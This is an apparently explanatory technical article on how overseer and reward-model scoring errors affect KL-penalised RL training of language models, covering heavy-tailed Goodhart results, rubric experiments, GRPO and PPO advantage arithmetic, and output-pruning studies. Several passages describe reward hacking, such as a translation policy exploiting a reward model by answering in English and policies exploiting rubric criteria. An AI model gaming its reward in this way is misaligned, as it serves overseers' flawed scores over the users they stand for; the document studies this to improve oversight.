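Reducing β further never raises quality above 1. Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but with these distributions it is 1, because middling outputs with quality near 1 need less luck than the others to reach a very high score. The overseer makes mistakes only on middling outputs, and those mistakes decide the outcome because they end up among its high scores.

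### The extreme top

*Catastrophic Goodhart* mainly concerns much rarer outputs still. Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy score as true quality plus an error and ask how fast the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the reference policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

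Suppose the chance that the reference policy's output scores above t is 1/t³. Its average score is then 1.5, and one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy that writes such outputs once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves the same, doubles the average proxy score to 3 with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats. With a threshold of a million and a frequency of one in a million, the same gain requires only about 0.00003 nats. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true quality isn't, such outputs score highly because of error, and as the threshold rises, the new policy's average true quality approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's.

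This is an extreme version of the case for the top, since errors on one output in a billion undo the protection that the KL penalty was supposed to give. The exponential argument also fails, because with heavy-tailed scores the average of exp(s/β) is infinite for every β, so there is no optimal policy of the form π*. No ordinary test of the overseer would find the errors, since it would never sample the outputs they occur on.

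Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β shrinks, provided that error and true quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and that quality has no upper limit. Independence is essential. The overseer that makes errors only on middling outputs violates it, and true quality stops at 1.

Tests on real reward models found no sign of catastrophe. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. A policy that produced the best one 1 percent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so rarer failures could exist.

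But light tails don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall under heavy optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depend on quality, for instance because the features that fool a reward model also make answers worse. They note that a bounded score rules out the heavy-tailed failure.

### The rubric experiment

Zhang and colleagues use bounded scores in their training experiment. The overseer is a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and an answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. GPT-4.1 writes the rubrics, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checks answers against them. Zhang and colleagues then train Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using GRPO with 16 answers per prompt and a β of 0.01.

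The experiment varies how GPT-4.1 refines the first draft of each rubric. GPT-4.1 compares two answers and adds or rewrites criteria to tell them apart. The "good" pairs come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" pairs come from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last version uses answers from 16 leading models. In one medical example, two "great" answers scored 18 out of 20 until GPT-4.1 refined the rubric to check whether the answer called for urgent imaging.

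GPT-4.1 also acts as the judge of true quality. The accuracy columns below show how often the rubric ranked two answers in the same order as GPT-4.1. The win rates compare the trained model with Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same base model.

| Rubric | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B's answers ("high") | Accuracy, base model's answers ("low") | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
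|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrefined | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| 1 good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| 1 great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| 4 great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The trained models improve down the table in all three domains. Scores on HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, show mostly the same pattern, rising from 0.300 for the unrefined rubric to 0.351 for the last one. In longer runs, models trained on unrefined rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then deteriorated quickly, while models trained on the most refined rubrics held up until late in training. These results fit the top-focused theory.

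But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy on the top answers. Between the first row and the last, the rubric's accuracy on the weaker answers also rose, from 66.2 to 69.8 percent. Those answers come from Qwen3-8B-Base, the model that GRPO trains, so the "low" column measures the rubric's accuracy on what the policy writes when training starts. The trained models could have improved because the rubric became more accurate on the weaker answers, on the top answers, or on both.

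The fairest test compares one good pair with one great pair. The great pair gave higher accuracy at the top and slightly lower accuracy below, and the trained models were better in every domain, which suggests that accuracy at the top matters more. Replacing four great pairs with four diverse ones suggests the opposite, because the models improved again even though accuracy fell at the top and rose below. Each accuracy figure is based on 1,000 prompts, so differences of one or two points could easily be chance, and neither comparison is strong evidence.

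Ties also complicate the result. The accuracy figures count a tie as a mistake, which is how an overseer can score 40 percent when random guessing would get 50. Some of the improvement at the top must therefore come from rubrics breaking ties, rather than from correcting answers they had ranked in the wrong order. The theorem doesn't include ties, so it doesn't predict how much breaking them should help.

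In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on pairs of answers to the health prompts. A reward model trained only on great answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a win rate of 22.4 percent, compared with 26.8 percent for one trained on the base model's own answers. The great answers came from a different model, so the reward model may have learned that model's style rather than what makes an answer good. So collecting better answers isn't enough to make an overseer accurate at the top of the policy's own range.

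That range also shifts during training. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) accept the case for the top but argue that a rubric fixed before training can't stay accurate there, because the policy starts writing answers that weren't available when the rubric was made. At each GRPO step, a judge model compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the policy's answer has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a prohibition, and any answer that breaks the prohibition scores zero. The comparison is meant to find errors like the one on A.

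In tests on two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, CARE was the only method whose win rate against GPT-4.1's answers kept improving through 300 training steps. But each new criterion also changes the scores of lower-ranked answers, so the gains don't come from the top alone.

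## How PPO and GRPO spread one scoring error over other outputs

The exponential formula gives the policy that KL-penalised training would reach if it ran to completion. Each training step uses advantages, which depend on a baseline as well as on the output's own score. One wrong score can therefore change how training treats outputs that the overseer scored correctly. How fast this happens depends on where the algorithm gets its baseline.

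A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so in practice the policy-gradient update is a sum over tokens:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_{<t} is the sequence of tokens before it, and A_t is the token's advantage. PPO and GRPO both build on this update and differ mainly in how they compute A_t.

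### PPO learns its baseline

PPO's learned baseline comes from a second network, the value network, which reads the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the final score. In its simplest form, the advantage is

$$A_t=s(y)-\beta\sum_{k\ge t}\log\frac{\pi(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}-V(x,y_{<t})$$

where s(y) is the proxy score and V is the value network's prediction. The sum in the middle is the KL penalty, which PPO for language models usually charges token by token as part of the reward.

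Suppose eight answers to a prompt deserve the scores 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1. The value network predicts 4.5, and the KL penalty is small enough to ignore. The overseer mistakenly gives a 7 to the answer that deserves a 4, so that answer's advantage goes from −0.5 to +2.5. The other seven advantages stay the same in this batch, because the value network's prediction doesn't depend on the batch's scores.

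In PPO, the error reaches the other answers later, through the value network, which is trained on each batch to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the scores. If one round of training moves V a hundredth of the way to the batch's average score, the error leaves V about 0.004 too high, and later batches correct this. But if the overseer overrates the same kind of answer in every batch, V eventually settles at 4.875, which lowers the advantage of each of the other seven answers by 0.375.

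The value network can also learn to recognise an overrated kind of answer from its first few lines. Once it predicts a 7 from those lines, the rest of the answer gets little advantage, and most of the undeserved credit goes to the opening tokens.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general formula, in which a parameter λ sets how far back the final score affects the advantages of earlier tokens. With λ = 1 it matches the formula above. With λ = 0.95, a common choice, an error of 3 points changes the last token's advantage by 3 but that of a token 100 places earlier by only about 0.02. The error then affects the early tokens mainly through V.

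PPO's clipping compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy generated the batch. With the usual limit of 20 percent, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by more than that if its advantage is positive, or fallen by more than that if its advantage is negative. This limits how far one batch can promote an overrated answer, but it doesn't correct the direction of the update. Schulman and colleagues point out that clipping doesn't change the first small step.

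Many PPO implementations also rescale advantages using the mean and spread of the whole batch. An error in one score then affects every output in the batch, including answers to other prompts, but only slightly. In a batch of 512 outputs, an error of 3 points moves the mean by 0.006.

### GRPO takes its baseline from the group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which needs no value network. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G outputs, and the advantage of output i is

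$$A_i=\frac{s_i-\operatorname{mean}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}{\operatorname{sd}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}$$

where sd is the standard deviation. Every token in the output gets the same advantage. GRPO puts the KL penalty in a separate term of the training objective, so the penalty doesn't enter A.

Both the baseline and the divisor come from the group's own scores, so an error on one output changes the whole group's advantages immediately. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, work out by how much. If the overseer scores output j too high by Δ, then

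$$\text{new mean}=\bar{s}+\frac{\Delta}{G},\qquad \text{new sd}^2=\text{sd}^2+\frac{2\Delta(s_j-\bar{s})}{G}+\frac{G-1}{G^2}\Delta^2$$

where s̄ is the original mean. An error of 3 points moves the mean by 0.375 in a group of eight, but by only 0.05 in a group of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used. Lambert notes that developers often run GRPO with far more outputs per prompt than PPO, because each output's advantage depends entirely on its peers.

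Errors that all the outputs share cancel out. The derivation in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that only the difference between an output's error and the group's average error matters. If an overseer scores all eight answers 3 points too high, the extra points have no effect on GRPO.

The harm from a shifted mean is also limited. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the group mean doesn't change the expected update as long as each score depends only on its own output. When an overrated output raises the mean, the rest of the group is pushed down. But those other outputs are a random sample of what the policy writes, and a policy can't make all its outputs less likely at once, so the pushes cancel on average. The effect on the overrated output doesn't cancel, and dividing by the spread of the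 scores adds another distortion.

In small groups, the shifts still add noise. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) replaces the mean with the median, which one extreme score hardly affects. With groups of two, the method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths problems from 78.9 to 83.5 percent. With groups of eight, accuracy rose only from 84.5 to 84.6 percent. The method also draws one extra output per group and measures spread differently, so the median may not account for the whole gain.

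### One error in a group of eight

The table applies GRPO's formula to the eight answers above. With correct scores, the mean is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 2.29. The other columns show the advantages after three different scoring errors.

| True score | Correct scores | Top two swapped | Middle two swapped | The 4 scored as 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.53 | +1.09 | +1.53 | +1.29 |
| 7 | +1.09 | +1.53 | +1.09 | +0.88 |
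| 6 | +0.65 | +0.65 | +0.65 | +0.46 |
| 5 | +0.22 | +0.22 | −0.22 | +0.05 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.22 | +0.22 | +0.88 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.77 |
| 2 | −1.09 | −1.09 | −1.09 | −1.19 |
| 1 | −1.53 | −1.53 | −1.53 | −1.60 |
| True score of the best-of-8 pick | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

Swapping the top two scores changes two advantages by 0.44 and makes best-of-8 selection pick the second-best answer. Swapping the middle two scores also changes two advantages by 0.44, but selection still picks the best answer. Training, however, now makes the better of the two middle answers less likely and the worse one more likely. Someone who checked only the overseer's top picks would notice only the first swap.

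Scoring the 4 as 7 doesn't affect selection either, but it changes all eight advantages. The overrated answer's advantage rises from −0.22 to +0.88, the same as that of the answer correctly scored 7. The best answer's advantage drops from 1.53 to 1.29, the largest fall among the correctly scored answers, because the higher mean and the wider spread both reduce it. A median baseline wouldn't help here, since the error moves the median from 4.5 to 5.5, further than it moves the mean.

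### Does every misordered pair mislead training?

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claim in *GRRM* that under GRPO "any ranking inversion yields adversarial gradients", meaning that the update misleads training whenever the overseer ranks two outputs in the wrong order. We can use the eight answers to test how much harm such an error does.

Suppose that these eight answers are all the policy ever writes for this prompt, that it writes them equally often, and that training can change each one's probability separately. (Real networks can't do this, since making one answer more likely usually makes similar ones more likely too.) A small step then changes average true quality in proportion to the sum of each answer's advantage times its true score. Swapping the scores of two answers whose true scores differ by d reduces this improvement by a fraction

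$$\frac{d^2}{42}$$

where 42 is the sum of the squared distances of the true scores from their mean. Swapping two neighbours costs 2.4 percent of the improvement, whether they are at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. Swapping two answers 3 points apart costs 21 percent. Only swapping the best and the worst costs more than 100 percent, so that the step makes the model worse.

Yang and colleagues are therefore right that every misordered pair makes the update worse. But an update with one misordered pair of neighbours still achieves nearly 98 percent of the possible improvement, so "adversarial" is too strong a word for most mistakes. Scoring the 4 as 7 reduces the improvement more, by 8.7 percent.

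The harm from reversing an advantage's sign also depends on which answer it belongs to. Reversing the best answer's advantage would remove 58 percent of the improvement, but reversing a middle answer's would remove only 1.2 percent. Kim reversed the signs of randomly chosen advantages during training and found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of reversals grew, with a drop of about 4 percent when 5 percent of the signs were wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates the damage from a typical sign error, because ordinary scoring errors mostly reverse small advantages, while random reversals affect large ones just as often.

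Swaps at the top and the bottom do equal harm in this calculation because it covers one step, from a policy that produces all eight answers equally often. As training continues, the policy produces more of the high-scoring answers, so they fill more of each group and errors among them affect more of each update. This is consistent with the exponential weights, under which errors at the top do far more harm.

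#### What happened when GRRM trained a translator

In machine translation, an overseer that scores each translation separately often gives several of them the same top score. If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Yang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter overseer, GRRM, instead ranks all the translations in a group together and gives scores that follow the ranking. They used it to train another 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, and compared the result with models trained on other overseers' scores.

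The overseer that ranked translations less accurately produced the better translator, which suggests that misordered pairs were not the main problem. On English-to-Chinese translations that people had graded, a conventional reward model ordered 66.5 percent of pairs correctly and GRRM ordered 62.1 percent. Training with the conventional reward model raised the English-to-Chinese translation score, as measured by a separate judge model, from 76.8 to only 77.0 points, while training with GRRM raised it to 87.9.

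The conventional reward model overrated English answers when the prompt asked for another language, and the policy exploited this by often answering in English. The reward model's mistake is the same kind as overrating answer A in the chest-pain example. The accuracy test used the outputs of ordinary translation systems, which probably contained few such failures. An average over misordered pairs is little help in detecting a mistake that the test pairs don't include.

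GRRM did order more pairs correctly on a harder test with idioms and slang, 73.9 percent against 58.8 percent, so better ranking may explain part of its advantage. But the experiment changed the whole overseer, including its ability to reason before scoring, so it can't isolate the effect of better ranking.

Scoring a group jointly also lets one error spread before GRPO computes any advantages, because misjudging one translation can change the others' scores. The argument that subtracting the mean is harmless on average also no longer applies under joint scoring. Gao and colleagues, in work on group-dependent scores separate from the reward-model experiments discussed earlier, prove that each output then gets some credit for lowering the other outputs' scores. This effect has a weight of 1/(G − 1) in a group of G outputs, so it is largest in small groups.

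### What dividing by the spread changes

Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes the best-known one, Dr. GRPO, which still subtracts the group mean but also doesn't divide by the length of the answer. When the overseer scores the 4 as 7, the other seven advantages all fall by 0.375, so the differences between them stay the same. The error then reduces the improvement by 3.6 percent instead of 8.7, so more than half of the reduction in ordinary GRPO comes from the larger divisor.

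Larger errors have a stronger effect. Suppose the overseer is a reward model with no upper limit on its scores, and it gives the best answer a 30 instead of an 8. All eight answers are still in the right order, so ranking accuracy is perfect and best-of-8 picks the right answer. But the mean rises to 7.25, so the answers that deserve 7, 6 and 5 now get negative advantages. The improvement from the step falls by 26 percent, more than ten times the drop from swapping two neighbours.

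Li, Tian and colleagues show that as such an error grows in a group of eight, the exaggerated output's advantage under GRPO approaches √7, or about 2.65, and all the others approach −0.38. Training then treats the second-best answer almost the same as the worst. Dr. GRPO keeps those answers apart, but the exaggerated one gets an advantage of 22.75, and this prompt has far more influence on the update than other prompts in the batch. Dividing by the spread therefore limits how much one extreme score can raise its own output's advantage, but it also shrinks the differences among the rest.

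Division also magnifies errors when the scores in a group are nearly equal. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes this in models that recommend items and are scored by the share of people who had named each item. If one recommendation in a group of eight matches one person out of 40 and the other seven match nobody, it gets an advantage of 2.65. It would get the same advantage if all 40 had named it. One model in the study drifted out of control when trained this way, with its KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally once the developers controlled the length of its lists, so the drift is a worst case. The problem is also much smaller with pass/fail scores, because the divisor varies by a factor of at most 1.51 across groups of eight that contain both passes and fails.

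Late in training, a policy may write only excellent answers. GRPO then stretches the small differences between their scores until they count as much as large differences did earlier, so the overseer has to tell excellent answers from great ones, as Zhang and colleagues argue. But GRPO also stretches small differences on a hard prompt where every answer is poor, and there the overseer's ranking of poor answers determines the whole update.

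### Groups of two

Vojnovic and Yun show that in a group of two outputs, the smallest possible, the advantages are +1 for the output with the higher score and −1 for the other, or zero for both if they tie. Scores of 8 and 7 therefore give the same advantages as scores of 8 and 1. The exaggerated 30 in the last example would do no harm here, but putting the two outputs in the wrong order reverses the whole update for that group.

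The two outputs are a random pair from everything the policy currently writes. An output with score rank u beats a random rival with probability u, so its average advantage is

$$u-(1-u)=2u-1$$

This rises linearly from −1 for the lowest-scoring output to +1 for the highest-scoring. Best-of-2 selection and training with groups of two therefore both depend on the overseer's accuracy across the whole range. A pair of mediocre outputs is as likely to be drawn as a pair near the top that is equally close in rank. Misordering a pair does more harm when the two outputs differ more in true quality, so the most relevant measure is accuracy on random pairs, with each pair weighted by that difference.

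In groups of two, the average effect of a training step is proportional to the covariance between score rank and true quality. For the overseer that ranks the top tenth correctly and everything else in reverse, this covariance starts out negative, with nearly half the magnitude of a perfect overseer's. Early in training, this overseer would therefore make the policy worse nearly half as fast as a perfect overseer would make it better.

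### Reinforcing the best of a bad group

GRPO can reinforce a failed output even when the overseer makes no mistake. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GRRM gives the best translation in a group a high relative score even if all of them are poor. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in tasks where each output is clearly right or wrong but worse failures get lower scores.

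An 8-billion-parameter model was trained to read two answers to a coding or maths question and say which was correct. A correct judgement scored 1 if it was confident and 0.5 if it was hesitant. A wrong judgement scored −1, or −2 if it was confident. In one group of eight outputs, the mean score was −1.125, so a wrong judgement that scored −1 got an advantage of +0.125 before any division by the spread of the scores. The group would have this mean if, for example, seven outputs scored −1 and one scored −2, and training would then make the seven wrong judgements more likely. In a representative batch from early in training, 18 percent of outputs were failures with positive advantages.

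Whether this is a defect depends on what the scores mean. If −1 is real progress over −2, reinforcing it could help the policy on the way to a correct answer. Garg and colleagues argue that a wrong output should never get a positive advantage in such tasks. Their method, CoRPO, changes the baseline to

$$\max(\text{pass mark},\ \text{group mean})$$

with a pass mark of 0 in this case. When a group does badly, the baseline stays at the pass mark and every failure gets a negative advantage. When the group's mean is above the pass mark, CoRPO works like GRPO without the division by the spread.

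The model trained on coding questions did slightly worse than with GRPO on new coding questions, averaging 65.5 percent accuracy instead of 67.1. It did slightly better on maths questions, which it hadn't trained on, with 61.7 percent instead of 60.2. The model trained on maths scored 61.5 percent on maths instead of 63.0, and 47.2 percent on coding instead of 47.0. These differences are too small to show that reinforcing failed outputs does much damage.

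CoRPO also changes which of the overseer's errors matter. Under GRPO, if all eight outputs fail, the overseer's ranking of the failures determines which ones become more likely. Under CoRPO, with the baseline at the pass mark, that ranking only affects how strongly training discourages each failure. But if the overseer mistakenly gives one of them 0.5, that output becomes the only one training reinforces. The overseer therefore has to be most accurate around the pass mark.

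## Experiments that train on only part of each group

If an output contributes nothing to training, dropping it should not make the trained policy worse. Researchers have dropped outputs in several ways, usually to save computing time, and their results are the most direct evidence of which parts of the ranking a policy learns from.

### Keeping the highest and lowest scores

Writing outputs takes much less memory than learning from them. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) measured this on a 3-billion-parameter model in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*. Updates ran out of memory beyond 32 outputs per processor, but the time to write each token kept falling until each processor was writing 512 outputs at once.

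Their method, PODS (policy optimization with down-sampling), therefore has the policy write n outputs for a prompt but updates on only m of them. In the main experiments m was a quarter of n, for example 16 outputs out of 64. The overseer still scores all n, but PODS computes GRPO's advantages from only the m scores it keeps.

PODS keeps the m outputs whose scores have the greatest variance. Xu and colleagues prove that this subset always consists of some of the highest-scoring outputs and some of the lowest-scoring ones. To see why, suppose a subset contains an output with score b, below the subset's mean μ, but leaves out an output with a lower score a. Replacing b with a changes the variance by

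$$\frac{(a-b)\,\big[(a-\mu')+(b-\mu)\big]}{m}$$

where μ′ is the mean after the swap. All three differences are zero or negative, so the variance can't fall. The same argument works above the mean, and repeating such swaps eventually empties the middle. With pass/fail scores and an even m, taking half from the top and half from the bottom is always optimal.

For the eight answers that deserve scores from 8 down to 1, the best subset of four is 8, 7, 2 and 1. Its variance is 9.25, compared with 1.25 for the top four.

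Xu and colleagues tested PODS on school maths, competition maths and chemistry questions, using Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. In all six set-ups, it reached ordinary GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast. They also compared ways of choosing 16 outputs from 64, using the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Throughout training, keeping the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs beat keeping only the highest-scoring ones. It also beat choosing outputs at random or evenly across the ranks. They report this comparison as accuracy curves, without final figures.

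Top-only training may have done badly because of its baseline, the mean score of the outputs it keeps, as well as because it lacked bad examples. If 16 or more of the 64 outputs get full marks, the top 16 all tie and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This probably happens often on easy problems. With graded scores, keeping only the answers scored 8, 7, 6 and 5 raises the baseline to 6.5, so training discourages the answers worth 6 and 5, although both are better than the policy's average.

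### Dropping outputs with small advantages

*CPPO* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the baseline problem by computing advantages from the whole group before dropping the outputs whose advantages are closest to zero. These outputs have the least direct effect on the update. In the earlier one-step calculation, the answers worth 8, 7, 2 and 1 account for 88 percent of the improvement, and the middle four for the other 12 percent.

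Lin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K. They sampled 16 outputs per problem, then tried several ways of discarding half of each group.

| Outputs kept | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| All 16 (ordinary GRPO) | 77.05% |
| 8 with the largest advantages, positive or negative | 77.67% |
| 8 at random | 76.98% |
| 8 with the highest scores | 76.83% |
| 8 with the smallest advantages, positive or negative | 74.23% |
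| 8 with the lowest scores | 73.32% |
| No training | 55.72% |

The first four results are too close to tell apart, because GSM8K's test set has about 1,300 problems and chance alone can move accuracy by a percentage point. Training on the top half was about as good as training on everything. This fits the top-focused view better than the PODS comparison does. Training on the bottom half was worse, but still produced more than four fifths of the improvement from training on everything.

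The discarded outputs still affected the result because their scores went into the group's mean and spread. An overseer that misjudged the bottom half would have changed the updates even in the run that trained only on the top half.

Training on the eight outputs with the smallest advantages in absolute value also worked surprisingly well, given that such outputs supposedly contribute little to training. One reason is that a small advantage doesn't always mean middling quality. If outputs are scored pass or fail and 12 of the 16 pass, each pass has an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73. Keeping the eight largest in absolute value then keeps all four failures but only four of the passes. On a harder problem with four passes, CPPO keeps every pass and drops eight failures. With pass-or-fail scores, it mainly removes extra examples of the more common result.

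In CPPO's experiments, a small group of outputs scored in the middle, because the checker gave one point for following the required format and up to two for a correct answer. In one example, an output with the right format and a wrong answer got an advantage of +0.04. Lin and colleagues argue that such outputs mislead the policy, and that accuracy sometimes rose because these outputs were dropped. When they kept only two of every 16 outputs, accuracy reached 80.41 percent and training ran almost five times as fast.

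Some of that gain could come from the extra prompts that CPPO fits into each update. Lin and colleagues also compared CPPO with GRPO using the same number of prompts and training outputs per update, and CPPO still did better. But CPPO chose its outputs from a larger pool, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing partly correct ones. The gain was also less clear on competition maths with a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 75.2 percent when the model trained on all 16 outputs, 77.2 with four, 75.2 with two and 72.8 with one.

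### What later pruning methods remove

Two methods from 2026 suggest that repetition among outputs matters as much as their rank. *Learn from the Gap* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes CPPO for applying the same pruning rule to every question. Its method, FastRL, sorts the outputs into levels by advantage and removes near-duplicates within each level, measuring similarity by shared word sequences. It keeps at least one output at every level, including the middle. On visual geometry problems, training ran about twice as fast on average, and accuracy on other visual reasoning tests rose by about 1.6 percent. Pruning accounts for only part of the speed-up, because FastRL also reduces the number of outputs the policy generates as training goes on.

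*GRPODropout* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removes outputs from the top of each group, choosing those that have positive advantages and that the policy already writes with high probability. Reinforcing these outputs teaches the policy little and reduces entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are. A policy with very low entropy keeps trying the same approach and stops discovering better ones.

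In one run with a 4-billion-parameter model, GRPODropout kept an average of about seven of the eight outputs in each group whose scores differed. Across three Qwen3 models and ten benchmarks, it scored 1.55 points higher than GRPO on average. Deng and colleagues also tried removing unlikely outputs with negative advantages instead of likely successes. On the 4-billion-parameter model, this scored 65.3, compared with 65.9 for removing likely successes and 63.0 for GRPO, so the policy could learn without some of the high-scoring outputs or some of the low-scoring ones.

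Removing successes makes the remaining advantages sum to less than zero, so GRPODropout shifts them to sum to zero again. Without this step, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score fell to 16.0, from 58.2 before training. The drop also suggests that the effect of leaving out an output depends heavily on what happens to the baseline.

### Training only on successes

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning goes further and discards every incorrect output. It is close to training on best-of-n picks, except that it can keep all the correct outputs instead of only one.

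In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of this approach with GRPO on maths problems, sampling four outputs per problem. The simple version is RAFT, and the improved one, RAFT++, adds PPO's clipping and a correction for outputs sampled from an earlier version of the policy. The figures below are average accuracies on three maths benchmarks.

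| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT, successes only | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++, successes only | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models and beat PPO. It learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. The policy's entropy had fallen quickly by then. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on failures helps mainly by keeping the policy exploring. When they changed the clipping so that unlikely tokens could gain probability more easily, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ improved late in training.

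They also found that training on some failures was harmful. With a basic policy-gradient method that has no baseline, removing prompts on which every output failed brought the largest improvement. GRPO already ignores such prompts under pass/fail scoring because the outputs all tie, but it would train on them if the outputs' scores differed.

Success-only training can also fail badly. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on three small models with every negative advantage set to zero. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, averaged 17.0 percent on English maths tests, compared with 25.6 after ordinary GRPO and 19.8 before training. With RAFT, it averaged 8.7. Removing negative advantages from GRPO lowered the other two models' scores much less, from 37.3 to 35.7 and from 20.1 to 19.8. Carrino and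 colleagues call negative feedback essential, which is too strong for the two larger models, although none of the three did better without it on these tests.

### Training only on failures

The opposite experiment gives stronger evidence against the view that training depends only on top-ranked outputs. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model only to avoid its wrong answers and another only to repeat its correct ones. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k is the accuracy best-of-k selection would achieve with a perfect overseer.

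The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the harder AIME 2025.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

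On MATH, the model that trained only on failures came within a point of PPO and GRPO at pass@1, although nothing in its training directly reinforced a correct answer. It also kept the untrained model's pass@256. The model that trained only on successes scored below the untrained model once each had four attempts at a problem, because it had concentrated on a few ways of solving each problem. The pass@256 figures for AIME are less reliable because the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

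Failure-only training moves probability to other things the policy might have written. When a wrong answer contains a certain token, the update makes that token less likely at that point and raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. If the policy gives the correct continuation a probability of 0.4 and a nonsensical one 0.1, the correct one's score rises four times as much. The updates also stop once the policy no longer makes the mistake, which helps preserve variety.

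The method therefore depends on the policy already being roughly able to do the task. Zhu and colleagues say that emphasizing failures is competitive when the starting model is strong, such as a Qwen model. They also found that giving successes a tenth of their usual weight worked slightly better than ignoring them. On MATH, this weighting reached 76.6 percent at pass@1 and 96.7 percent at pass@256.

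These results rule out the idea that training uses only the best outputs. If an overseer mistook failures for successes, failure-only training would lose the examples it needs. But the results don't show that an overseer has to rank bad outputs accurately among themselves. Every failure had the same score in these experiments, so the overseer only had to separate right answers from wrong ones, and could do that even if it confused very bad answers with fairly bad ones.

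### Why dropping the middle doesn't make its errors harmless

CPPO discarded half of each group and still matched GRPO, which is evidence against the claim that every middle-ranked output is important. However, CPPO and PODS drop outputs after the overseer has scored them, so the overseer's scores determine which outputs are middle-ranked.

In the eight-answer example, if the overseer swaps the scores of the answers worth 5 and 4, both stay in the middle. A method that keeps only the two highest-scored and two lowest-scored answers drops them, so the mistake has no effect. But if the overseer gives the answer worth 4 a score of 7, that answer ties for second place with the answer worth 7. This error reduced the improvement from one ordinary GRPO step by 8.7 percent. If PODS breaks the tie at random, half the time it keeps the overrated answer and drops the better one, which reduces the step's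 improvement by 20 percent. The average loss is about 10 percent, so pruning gives no protection against this error.

PODS would also discard the best of the eight answers if the overseer underrated it at 4.5, because that score would put it in the middle. In both cases, the important mistake is about which outputs belong in the middle. Checking the outputs that remain after pruning could expose the overrated answer but not the underrated one, which PODS has already discarded.

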